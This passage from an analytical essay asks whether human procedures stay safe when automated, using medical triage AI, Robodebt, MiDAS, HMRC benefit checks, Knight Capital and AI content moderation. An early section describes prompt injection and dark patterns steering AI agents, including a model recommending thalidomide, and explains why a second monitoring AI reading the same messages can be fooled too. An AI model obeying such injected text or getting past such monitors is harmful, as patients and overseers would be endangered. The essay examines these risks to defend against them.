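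The consequences also differ. A nurse who clicks on a phishing link may give an attacker access to the hospital's computers, but still treats chest pain as urgent. Phishing rates therefore show that people are easy to deceive, but not that outsiders can easily change the rules those people follow.

*DECEPTICON* (2025) directly compares people with AI agents, although not in medicine. Two hundred people and several AI agents did tasks on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that steer visitors into choices they didn't intend, such as paying for an unwanted extra. The designs succeeded with people in 31% of tasks on artificial sites and 33% on real ones, but with the agents in more than 70% on both. They also worked better on larger models and on models that did more reasoning.

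### How resistant newer models are

Some models resist manipulation much better than others. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), AI agents chose between businesses in a simulated market, and some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of the six strategies tested, including prompt injection. Some other models sent all their payments to the manipulative businesses.

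Yet Lee and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it recommended thalidomide in four of five runs. A model's resistance therefore depends on the attack and on the software around the model, so a hospital can't rely on a single score from a supplier.

All these injection results are from 2025, and the major developers have released newer models since. The 2026 triage studies used honest messages, so they don't show how well newer models resist injection. Newer models may resist much better, but a hospital board would need tests of the version it plans to use, connected to the hospital's own records and software, by testers free to change their approach after each failure.

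### Limiting what a model may do

A company can also limit the harm from a successful prompt injection. If Utah's system works as Pavelle describes, ordinary software checks the drug against an approved list and takes the dose from the patient's records. That software doesn't interpret the conversation, so nothing a patient types can add OxyContin to the list. Even if the AI told a patient they would get a triple dose, the pharmacy wouldn't receive that order.

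Checks that depend on the conversation offer less protection. Doctronic has a second AI, called "guardian", that monitors conversations for risky behavior and medical emergencies. Because the guardian reads the same messages as the first AI, a text that misleads one might mislead both. A physician who reviews the case is much less likely to follow an injected instruction, but may rely on a summary that the manipulated AI wrote. The medical students in the study by Gourabathina and colleagues recommended less care after reading AI summaries that nobody had tampered with.

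Limiting an AI's actions also leaves the decisions it is allowed to make open to manipulation. A patient in Utah who wants to avoid a delay might try to make the AI renew a blood thinner when it should refer the case to a physician. The patient could try the same thing with a nurse by lying about a stomach ulcer, but a text that worked on the AI could spread to other patients. Pavelle doubts that many people would bother, since he does not know of "a large black market for statins". That is a fair point about theft, but it applies less to patients in a hurry.

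A hospital could let a triage model raise the level of urgency set by a fixed questionnaire, but never lower it. Text in a patient's message could then lead to an unnecessary appointment, but it could not hide an emergency that the questionnaire had caught. However, the model could not correct an overly cautious questionnaire, and it might add many false alarms of its own. The chatbots that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested recommended overly urgent care in almost half of all cases.

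Each of these limits makes the system less useful, so companies have a reason to loosen them once the system seems to work. Utah's October pilots, which Vaidya describes, could already go beyond renewals. An AI that is allowed to choose a treatment can do more damage after a successful prompt injection than one that is only allowed to renew a prescription, even if it is no easier to manipulate.

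## Whether a safe practice stays safe at scale: fraud detection

A procedure can become unsafe when an organization applies it to many more people, even if nobody attacks it or gets a step wrong. Fraud investigators have time for only a few cases, so they pick the suspicious ones. A computer can run the same test on everybody, but then the investigators' good record is weaker evidence about the computer than it appears.

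### The same test on different claims

Suppose an insurer has a test that catches 90% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. Its investigators use the test on 10,000 claims that already look suspicious, 10% of which are fraudulent. The insurer then automates the test and runs it on a million ordinary claims, 1% of which are fraudulent.

| | 10,000 suspicious claims | 1 million ordinary claims |
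|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest claims | 9,000 | 990,000 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 900 | 9,000 |
| Honest claims flagged | 180 | 19,800 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 83% | 31% |

The test is equally accurate in both columns. What differs is the base rate, the share of claims that are fraudulent to begin with. A flag multiplies the odds of fraud by a fixed amount:

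odds after a flag = odds before × (0.90 ÷ 0.02) = odds before × 45.

A flag raises the probability of fraud from 10% to about 83% for a suspicious claim, but only from 1% to about 31% for an ordinary one, so most customers flagged on ordinary claims are honest. For 83% of the flags on ordinary claims to be correct, the test would have to flag only 0.18% of honest customers, an eleventh of its present rate.

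The investigators' choice of cases therefore helped make their work safe, although it isn't part of the written test. An insurer that copies the test exactly without also selecting cases meets the second premise of the same-procedure argument but not the third.

### How a backlog grows

The million claims produce 28,800 flags. If they arrive evenly over a year of 250 working days, the insurer gets about 115 a day. Suppose its staff can review 40. The backlog after t working days is then

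(115 − 40) × t,

or 18,750 cases after a year. A customer whose claim joins the queue at that point will wait about 470 working days, nearly two years. When investigators tested only the suspicious claims, they had about four flags a day and could review each one immediately.

The same thing happened to Waymo's remote staff within hours during the San Francisco blackout, but a queue of appeals can build up for months before managers notice. Some people waiting will also give up, which shortens the queue, so a low number of appeals is poor evidence that the decisions are right.

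### What Australian officers did with averages

These effects appeared in two large government schemes, Robodebt in Australia and MiDAS in Michigan. Both applied fixed rules that people had written, and neither used machine learning.

Australia's Department of Human Services paid income support to people with low earnings. Under Robodebt, which began with pilots in 2015 and ran until 2019, the department compared the earnings people had declared with the figures their employers had sent to the tax office. If the figures differed and the person could not explain why, the software spread the employer's total evenly over the period of employment, often a whole year, and billed the person for any benefits they would not have qualified for if they had earned that average throughout.

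Officials defended this as long-standing practice, and in February 2017 the department told the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, that it had been averaging incomes "since the early 1980's". That was true, but its officers had used averages very differently. *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*, a report by the acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn (2017), describes the earlier process. An officer first asked the person for payslips. If those did not settle the matter, the officer used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. The department's guidelines allowed averaging only after the officer had tried "every possible means" of finding the actual income, and they listed the ways averaging could produce a wrong debt.

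The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme found that officers had averaged incomes "relatively seldom, usually by agreement with the recipient", as quoted in LSJ, an Australian legal magazine.

Agreement mattered because averaging is accurate for some people and badly wrong for others. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights. She truthfully declares that she is earning nothing. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the software calculates that she was entitled to only A$50 a fortnight, and bills her for

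13 × A$450 = A$5,850.

She owes nothing, because Australian law bases the benefit on what a person earns each fortnight. If she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, the average would have been right. An officer who averaged someone's income with their agreement had some evidence that the income was steady. The software averaged incomes without such evidence, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) notes that many recipients' earnings varied significantly from one fortnight to the next.

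### From 20,000 cases to 783,000

The department had been finding about 300,000 discrepancies a year and investigating the 20,000 or so with the highest risk. For 2016–17, it planned about 783,000 reviews, 39 times as many. To handle that many, it removed most of the work officers had done on each case.

| | Manual reviews | Robodebt, from September 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | The 20,000 with the highest risk each year | All the remaining discrepancies |
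| First step | An officer checks the file and contacts the person | The software sends a letter |
| Missing payslips | The officer can require the employer's records | The person has to find them |
| No reply | The officer writes to the employer | The software averages the income |
| Period covered | Usually the latest year | Up to about five years back |

The overview of the Royal Commission's findings, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), shows that people had little chance to correct a mistake. The department had told recipients to keep payslips for only six months. It wrote to old addresses and left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters so that people would reply online. At its height, the scheme notified 20,000 people a week, as many as officers had investigated in a year. By January 27, 2017, it had used averaged earnings to raise debts against 99,404 people,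 or 76% of those who had gone through the system.

The selection of cases also mattered. Glenn noted that the earlier cases were generally riskier, so the full rollout may have included more discrepancies that were not debts. The Royal Commission thought the 20,000 files already reviewed each year had probably yielded most of the money.

Even so, Glenn concluded in April 2017 that the debts were accurate, "based on the information which is available" to the department. He relied partly on a comparison with the manual process. About 20% of the people contacted under Robodebt turned out to have no debt. When officers did the work, that share had ranged from 17% in 2007 to 25.5% in 2010.

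The two figures are similar but measure different things. When an officer raised a debt, the payroll records had usually confirmed it. Under Robodebt, a person who never replied also counted as having a debt. If 40 of every 100 people reply, as in the department's 2015 pilot, and half of those clear themselves, the recorded share with no debt is 20%. That share stays at 20% even if half of the 60 who didn't reply could also have cleared themselves, which would mean 30 people have false debts.

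Few people appealed in the pilot either (about 2%). But reviewers changed the debt in five of the first eight appeals they decided and cancelled it in two. Most of the errors were small, and eight cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but the low number of appeals had not revealed these errors.

### What the Royal Commission found

The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In-house lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might conflict with the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. Minister Shorten quoted the Commission's finding of "a constant misrepresentation" on this point (Department of Social Services, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*).

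The Ombudsman's favorable report became one of the government's main defenses. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation for that report, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the original proposal. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to it. An outside review of a safety argument provides little assurance if the organization under review misrepresents how its procedure works.

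Appeals did not stop the scheme. Some members of the appeals tribunal ruled that an average could not by itself prove a debt. The department corrected those individual cases and kept averaging everyone else's income. Few outsiders noticed, because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level.

The government stopped raising debts on averages alone in November 2019, after its most senior legal adviser concluded that averages could not prove a debt existed. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, nearly A$2,000 each on average, and wrote off another A$1.751 billion. The scheme also failed to save labor as intended, because the department had to bring in many temporary workers to answer inquiries.

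### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency went further, using a computer system to accuse people of fraud rather than just bill them. From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). No employee took part in the decision in many of these cases. Bridge Michigan reports that the state later acknowledged that no person had checked the system's conclusions and that it had imposed large penalties automatically.

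The state then reviewed 22,427 cases and found that 93% of the automatic findings, about 20,900, were false accusations (Associated Press, 2017). Base rates alone probably can't explain such a high error rate. A test as accurate as the insurer's would be wrong that often only if about one claim in 600 were fraudulent, so the rules were probably poor as well.

The agency also reviewed cases in which staff had some part. By May 2017, it had rechecked 14,454 of roughly 28,000 such cases and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%, according to State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Averaging was a problem in these cases too. The agency had averaged people's quarterly wages in 72% of the reversals.

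Human involvement may have halved the error rate, though the cases may also have differed in other ways. The findings were still unreliable with human involvement. An employee given the same averaged wages as the computer, with no payroll records to check them against, has little basis for reaching a different answer.

If the agency had reversed the rest of the staff cases at the same rate, it would have found about 34,000 false accusations in total. The agency later put the figure at about 40,000, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023).

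As in Australia, the agency used its new capacity to search old records. InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* reports that a state lawyer told a court MiDAS had reassessed claims from a further six years back. A September 2014 report quoted by Government Technology put tasks from the agency's previous system at 33% of its workload and predicted that the backlog would continue.

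Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's finding that many of the accused missed the deadline to appeal because the agency had not notified them properly. The fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of the cases that were appealed. Innocent people are more likely to appeal than guilty ones, so that figure alone could overstate the system's error rate, but the state's own review, which did not depend on who had appealed, produced nearly the same result.

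The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Two years later, it was refunding more than $20.8 million (State of Michigan, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). A separate lawsuit ended in a $20 million settlement, which a judge approved in January 2024 (State of Michigan, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). Only about 3,000 people qualified for a share of it (University of Michigan's Ford School, 2024).

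### Britain's child benefit checks

A more recent British scheme, which also matched data rather than using machine learning, went wrong soon after expanding from a successful pilot. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, compared its child benefit records with airline travel data to find parents who had left the country. In the 2024 pilot, 15 investigators removed 2,600 people who were no longer entitled to the benefit and stopped £17 million in wrong payments, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*. HMRC then received funding for 180 more staff and, from August 2025, opened 23,794 inquiries in about three months.

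During the pilot, HMRC checked early on whether a parent was still on a British payroll, which is good evidence that a family has not emigrated. It dropped that check for the rollout. As a result, it suspended payments to many more eligible families, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*. Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (2026) reports that the auditors attributed one of the program's errors partly to staffing problems.

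The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) found that investigators confirmed 54% of the matches they examined in the pilot as ineligible, but only 38% in the rollout. For every 100 ineligible claimants HMRC confirmed, the number of other people it investigated rose from about 85 to 163. HMRC's own count, sent to Parliament in March, was slightly better, with wrong payments in 9,600 of 23,800 cases, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). Even on that count, HMRC investigated about 14,200 families who had not been wrongly paid.

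A minister told Parliament that HMRC noticed the problem in mid-October, restored the payroll check and applied it to cases already open (Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* (2026)). HMRC also stopped suspending payments at the start of an inquiry. The pilot had provided real evidence that the method worked, but only when it included the payroll check.

### Machine learning in benefit checks

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing an AI model that selects claims to review under Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that staff will make all the decisions. It also reports concerns about bias, transparency and stress for claimants.

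A month earlier, a member of Parliament had asked the department how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals had proved correct, and how the results differed between groups. The department answered that it does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026)). Both statements can be true, because a review of a claim is not a fraud investigation, and an employee handles the claim before any investigation. But the answer gave no figures on accuracy or differences between groups, and base rates matter most when choosing cases.

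The same answer put benefit fraud at 2.2%. That figure may not be the share of claims that are fraudulent, but if it were, and the department's model were as accurate as the insurer's test, about half of the model's flags would be wrong. That error rate might be acceptable if reviewers had the time and documents to clear people quickly, because a review of someone's claim does much less harm than a fraud penalty.

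A model that learns from past cases can also overestimate fraud, because an agency knows the truth only about claims that somebody investigated, and investigators chose those claims because they looked suspicious. Suppose 10% of the claims a model learns from were fraudulent, but only 1% of the ordinary claims it then scores are. If the two groups are otherwise alike, its estimates of the odds of fraud will be 11 times too high, so a claim that it rates as 50% likely to be fraudulent really has about an 8% chance. An agency can correct for this by investigating a random sample of ordinary claims, but officials may be reluctant to use investigators' time on people they have no reason to suspect.

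People make mistakes in this work too. The department had to rescind almost 200 fines from 2023 to 2025 because of procedural errors and "insufficient evidence", according to Civil Service World's *DWP gives back thousands of pounds in wrongly-collected fraud penalties* (2026). That is far fewer than Robodebt's 381,000 refunds, but it includes only the mistakes the department found, and issuing fines by hand limited how many mistakes it could make.

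### The case for checking everyone

Supporters of automated checks can answer that selection protects guilty people as well as innocent ones. In Australia, officers never looked at about 280,000 of the 300,000 discrepancies found each year. In the insurer's example, running the test on a million claims catches 9,000 frauds, ten times as many as the investigators caught. HMRC expects its travel checks to save £366 million over five years, even after the failures of the first rollout.

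Some fraud, such as the reused windscreen photograph in the insurance office, is easy to miss without access to every file. If each of the 50 clerks compares the photographs in the 20 claims they decide in a day, together they compare about 2.4 million pairs a year, out of about 31 billion pairs in the office's 250,000 yearly claims. They would therefore find about one reused photograph in 13,000. A model that compares every pair could find nearly all of them. If it wrongly matched one pair in 10 million, it would also produce about 3,100 false matches a year, or 12 or 13 a working day, which one employee could dismiss by looking at the photographs. Here a larger scale makes the office safer, because an employee can check each match quickly and nobody loses money while waiting for the result.

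Automated checks can also treat similar cases the same way. Investigators who choose their own cases may suspect people because of an accent or an address, while a rule that covers everyone gives the same result whichever official opens the file. This is an advantage only if the rule accounts for the differences that matter. Robodebt treated a person with a steady wage the same as a person who worked for half the year, although the law distinguished between them.

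If investigators were already good at choosing which cases to check, the extra fraud that wider checks find is also likely to be worth less per case. The Royal Commission heard evidence that fraud in the welfare system was "miniscule", and Robodebt never reached its expected savings. Nobody knows how many of the debts it recovered were smaller than the cost of recovering them.

### Whether better accuracy would have been enough

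Robodebt's software generally calculated correctly when people entered the right figures, despite some technical faults. The error came from missing information about when people earned their income. No formula could have recovered this from the annual total, because many different patterns of work add up to the same amount. A machine-learning model might have guessed the pattern more accurately, but the law required evidence of what the person had actually earned. The department could have got that evidence by writing to employers, as its officers used to do, but much of the planned saving came from not doing so.

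Better accuracy would have helped much more in Michigan. If MiDAS had been wrong in 10% of the 22,427 cases instead of 93%, about 2,200 people would have been falsely accused instead of 20,900. Each would still have been penalized automatically, with a poor chance of contesting the penalty. The settlement covered people who had to pay, or lost their tax refunds, without an opportunity to be heard. In the order, the judge traced every class member's claim to "this lack of due process", which a lower error rate would not have fixed.

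The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) followed the same reasoning in its recommendations on automated decisions. It called for a clear way to seek review, a plain explanation of how each process works, and publication of the rules so that independent experts can examine them. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

A second check can help more than modestly improving the first test. Suppose the insurer's staff investigate all 28,800 flagged claims before anyone loses money, and their reviews are as accurate as the test and independent of it. They would confirm 8,100 of the 9,000 frauds and wrongly accuse 396 honest customers instead of 19,800, so about 95% of the final accusations would be correct. But at 40 reviews a day, the work would take nearly three years. The insurer would have to hire more people or flag only as many claims as its staff can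 investigate.

A language model could do part of that work by writing to employers or garages and reading their replies, which would restore a step that Robodebt removed. It would count as a second check only if it brought in new evidence. If it only reread the file that triggered the flag, it could easily repeat the first mistake.

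## Whether errors outrun correction: content moderation

Robodebt ran for about three years after its full launch, and MiDAS for almost two, before officials stopped the wrong decisions. Social media companies make decisions much faster, using software to decide whether to remove millions of posts. A fault in that software can cause thousands of wrong removals before anyone notices the first.

The number depends partly on the time to stop, which is the time between the first wrong decision of a kind and the moment such decisions cease. If mistakes occur at a steady rate,

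wrong decisions before correction = decisions per hour × error rate × hours to stop.

Suppose human moderators decide 2,000 posts an hour, and a badly worded rule leads them to get 5% wrong. If their managers correct the rule after six hours, the moderators will have made 2,000 × 0.05 × 6, or 600 wrong decisions. A model that decides 200,000 posts an hour, with the same error rate and the same six hours, will have made 60,000. To keep the number at 600, the company would have to cut the error rate to 0.05% or stop the model much sooner:

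| Decisions an hour | Time to stop that allows 600 wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 6 hours |
| 20,000 | 36 minutes |
| 200,000 | 3.6 minutes |
| 2,000,000 | 22 seconds |

Reviewers can notice mistakes sooner when the work speeds up, provided they recheck more decisions per hour. Suppose they recheck one decision in 1,000, chosen at random, and recognize every error they see. On average, they see the first error after 1,000 wrong decisions, which takes ten hours at the slower speed and six minutes at the faster one. But if engineers then need two hours to find the cause and change the software, the fast model makes another 20,000 wrong decisions, compared with 200 at the slower speed. To keep rechecking one decision in 1,000, the company also needs 200 rechecks an hour instead of two. If it keeps doing only two, noticing the error takes an average of ten hours at either speed, and the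 fast model makes 100,000 wrong decisions in that time.

Human moderators across a company's 100 offices might also review 200,000 posts an hour, and at the same error rate they would make as many mistakes in six hours as the model. So the model's speed is a disadvantage only if it handles more cases than people did, or if people would have caught the mistake sooner. The model has an advantage only if someone is ready to change the software, because one change can stop the mistake everywhere.

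### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, the trading firm that the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case cited, had nobody ready to correct its software's errors. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2013) found that on August 1, 2012, the software sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million. A human trader who lost count of a customer's shares could have made the same kind of mistake, but could not have sent about 1,500 orders a second.

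The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a routine update. A technician missed one of eight servers when installing new code, and no colleague checked the work. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had counted the shares bought so that it could stop when a customer's order was full, but engineers moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function. Knight installed the update over several days, but this precaution didn't help because the orders that triggered the old function didn't arrive until August 1.

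Knight had several chances to stop sooner. About an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system began emailing staff about the error. Nobody acted on the 97 messages because Knight had not set them up as alerts. At the opening, senior staff saw huge positions building up, but the monitoring screen didn't show the limits or sound an alarm. Engineers then tried to repair the software while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made those servers fail the same way as the eighth. The firm had no procedure telling them when to disconnect from the market.

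An automatic stop could have blocked the orders much sooner. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades collected, but had not linked it to anything that could block orders. The firm built up about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes. If those positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about a second.

Automatic stops work best when a fault changes something easy to count. A social network could halt its moderation software when account suspensions reach three times the usual number. That would catch a sudden wave of mistaken suspensions, but not a case where the software misreads a rule and removes the wrong posts while the total stays normal. The stop might also trigger during a real spam attack, when the network needs the software most.

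### YouTube's switch to automated removal

In March 2020, YouTube sent many of its human reviewers home because of the pandemic, which created a natural experiment in removing a human check. Software was already flagging most of the videos that YouTube removed, nearly 5.3 million of 5.9 million in the last quarter of 2019, according to Android Central's *YouTube removed nearly 6 million videos for violations in a three-month period*. But YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the software normally passed suspicious videos to reviewers, who cleared millions of them every quarter.

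With fewer reviewers, YouTube could remove only the videos they had time to check or let the software remove more videos by itself. It chose the software, knowing that some of the removed videos would not have broken any rules. Tubefilter (2020) gives the number of removals before and after the switch, and Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* covers the appeals.

| | October to December 2019 | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
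|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.9 million | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 109,000 | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 23,000 | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 22% | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated per 1,000 removed | 4 | 7 | 14 |

After the switch, people appealed about as often as before (just under 3% of removals), but their appeals succeeded twice as often. The total number of wrong removals is much harder to estimate. If unappealed removals were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 5.6 million of the 11.4 million removed videos broke no rules. The true figure is probably well below that, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but it could still be far above the 161,000 videos that YouTube reinstated. The quarterly rates are also approximate, because a reinstated video may have been removed in an earlier quarter, as Google's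 *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* notes.

In the experiment, YouTube also deliberately accepted lower accuracy in areas such as child safety and violent extremism when it removed the human check. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports that removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. Because YouTube made both changes at once, the results don't measure how accurate the software could have been with more cautious settings. They also predate the use of large language models in moderation. They do show how much the reviewers had contributed, even though software did most of the finding.

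In September 2020, YouTube brought back more human reviewers. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the *Financial Times* that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans", according to Tubefilter. He also said that computers lacked people's grasp of cultural context, according to YouGov. The *Financial Times* found that the removals included "a significant proportion that broke no rules", as quoted by Nieman Lab.

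### Meta's replacement of reviewers

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is now making a similar change with more capable software, and intends it to last. In March 2026, it announced that more advanced AI would take over much of the work of its outside moderation contractors (Meta, 2026). It promised that "Our Community Standards aren't changing", which is the same-procedure argument if "procedure" means the written rules. Meta also said it would use the new systems only after they had consistently outperformed its existing methods. In early tests, they caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

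*Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that language models had replaced people for about half of Meta's review requests by June. Meta aimed to automate at least 90% for some kinds of violation by the end of the year. The company said its models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and found 10% more violations.

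If those figures hold in daily use, they are an improvement, but a small one compared with the effect of speed. A model with 13% fewer errors makes as many wrong decisions as people do if it handles 15% more posts, or if the company takes 15% longer to stop a fault. As with the insurance customers who write poor English, mistakes can also increase for some users, such as those who post in languages other than English, even when the average improves.

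Several unnamed Meta employees told the *Guardian* in November that the new systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English. According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026), one of them described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Several times, this employee went to raise a problem with a moderation team and found the whole team gone. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Meta's response that everyone is subject to "the same set of rules" and that users can appeal.

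Both accounts could be accurate. A model may make fewer mistakes per post while the company becomes slower to correct them, because it has dismissed the people who would have noticed them. If the error rate fell by 13% but the time to stop doubled, each fault would produce 74% more wrong decisions. Meta's published averages don't include the time to stop, and the employees gave no measurements of it.

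### Mistaken suspensions

In 2025, tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned their accounts, and more than 500 of them contacted the BBC. According to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*, many said Meta had falsely accused them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. That June, Meta also suspended many Facebook groups, some with hundreds of thousands of members or more. Social Media Today reports that Meta blamed a technical error and that many administrators learned their groups would return within 48 hours.

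These complaints don't establish an error rate, because some of the people who complained may have broken the rules and Meta never published how many bans it reversed. The complaints also don't show how well the language models Meta announced in 2026 perform.

In October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, during the movement's national day of action to encourage early voting. The account went down at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, at the height of the events, and stayed down for around 90 minutes. Its administrators could not get in for several hours more. Wallace reports that Meta first blamed unusually heavy activity. The next day, Meta said its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and had wrongly taken down the account. Meta had therefore restored the account before settling on an explanation, which makes it harder to know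 whether the same fault had affected other accounts.

In Brazil, after President Lula's campaign complained of restrictions during the election, Meta told the electoral court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. This usefully limits how long a mistake can last. But No Kings was visible again within 90 minutes, so even a two-hour deadline would not have helped it.

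### Whether people catch the model's mistakes

Companies often promise that people will review automated decisions, as Utah did for prescription renewals. This is difficult partly because there are so many decisions. If a model decides 200,000 posts an hour and a reviewer needs a minute for each, checking them all would take more than 3,300 reviewers working at once. Checking 1% takes 33 reviewers. That may be enough to reveal a fault that affects many posts, but it directly corrects at most 1% of the wrong decisions. The rest depend on users to appeal, and appeals can form a backlog too.

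Even when reviewers see a wrong decision, they may accept it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. It also describes approval fatigue, in which people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention. The paper is about people who supervise AI agents, but moderators also approve long runs of similar decisions.

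In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20% of the time, and the most experienced 45%.

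Suppose a moderation model is wrong on 5% of posts and people review every decision. If the reviewers catch errors as often as the most experienced radiologists, about 2.7% of the decisions will still be wrong, or 4% if they catch them only as often as the least experienced. These figures exclude any correct decisions the reviewers overturn. Moderating posts differs from reading mammograms, so a company would have to measure how often its own reviewers catch errors, for instance by planting known errors among the model's decisions.

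Appeals can fail in the same way. One banned Instagram user spent a month appealing. According to Slashdot, the BBC understood that a human moderator had checked the case in June and upheld the ban. At the end of July, Instagram restored the account and apologized, saying he had done nothing wrong. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about the case, he lost the account again, along with his Facebook account. It isn't known whether the moderator had seen the software's verdict before deciding.

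Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. A company could therefore show reviewers the post and the rules but hide the model's verdict. This takes more time per case, because reviewers have to judge the post themselves instead of confirming an answer. YouTube similarly assigns each appeal to a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision, which helps guard against people defending their own mistakes.

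People can also lose the skills they need to review a machine's work. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get for when they must take over. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors in four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one growth of a certain type in 28.4% of examinations. Afterward, the rate in examinations without AI fell to 22.4%. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so differences between the patients could explain some of the drop.

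Moderators who handle only the model's hardest cases may become better at those, but they will see fewer ordinary posts for comparison. A shortage of good human decisions could also affect the models. Meta trained its models partly on human reviewers' past decisions, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. If later reviewers mostly approve what a model suggests, a new model trained on their decisions will repeat the old one's mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues warn of this kind of feedback loop.

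They recommend rotating reviewers before they tire, training them to recognize fatigue, and having them keep practicing the underlying task. The EU's AI Act also relies on human oversight, requiring that people be able to monitor and override high-risk AI systems. But Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act's approach suits autonomous agents poorly. The EU has also postponed the high-risk obligations until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

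### The harm that fast removal prevents

Slow moderation also harms people. If a post that incites violence gets 1,000 views an hour, it will have 6,000 views by the time a moderator removes it six hours later. A model that removes it in 3.6 minutes cuts that to 60. Of the videos YouTube removed in the second quarter of 2020, 44% had no views and more than 70% had fewer than ten, according to the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020). These figures overstate the harm prevented, because some of the videos were harmless and some would never have found an audience, but people working through a queue could hardly have removed so many videos so early.

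Later correction cannot undo some of this harm. *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, from the digital rights network APC, cites past moderation failures in which online abuse quickly led to persecution offline. APC disagrees with Meta and argues that cutting moderation teams puts people in danger. Both positions depend on how quickly and accurately a platform acts in the languages where the danger is greatest.

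Automation can also spare moderators from looking at the worst material all day. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the journalist Charles Arthur's complaint that critics object both when human moderators suffer trauma and when AI replaces them. Meta lists repetitive reviews of graphic content among the tasks it wants to give to AI. Protecting moderators from trauma is a strong reason to automate these reviews, even if the model is no more accurate than people.

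### Why reversibility matters

Supporters of fast automated moderation also point out that a company can undo many mistakes at once, as Meta expected to do with the suspended Facebook groups. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm remains after the reversal. If N decisions are wrong, each does a lasting harm f and a further harm c for every hour until someone reverses it, and the reversal takes t hours on average, then

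total harm = N × (f + c × t).

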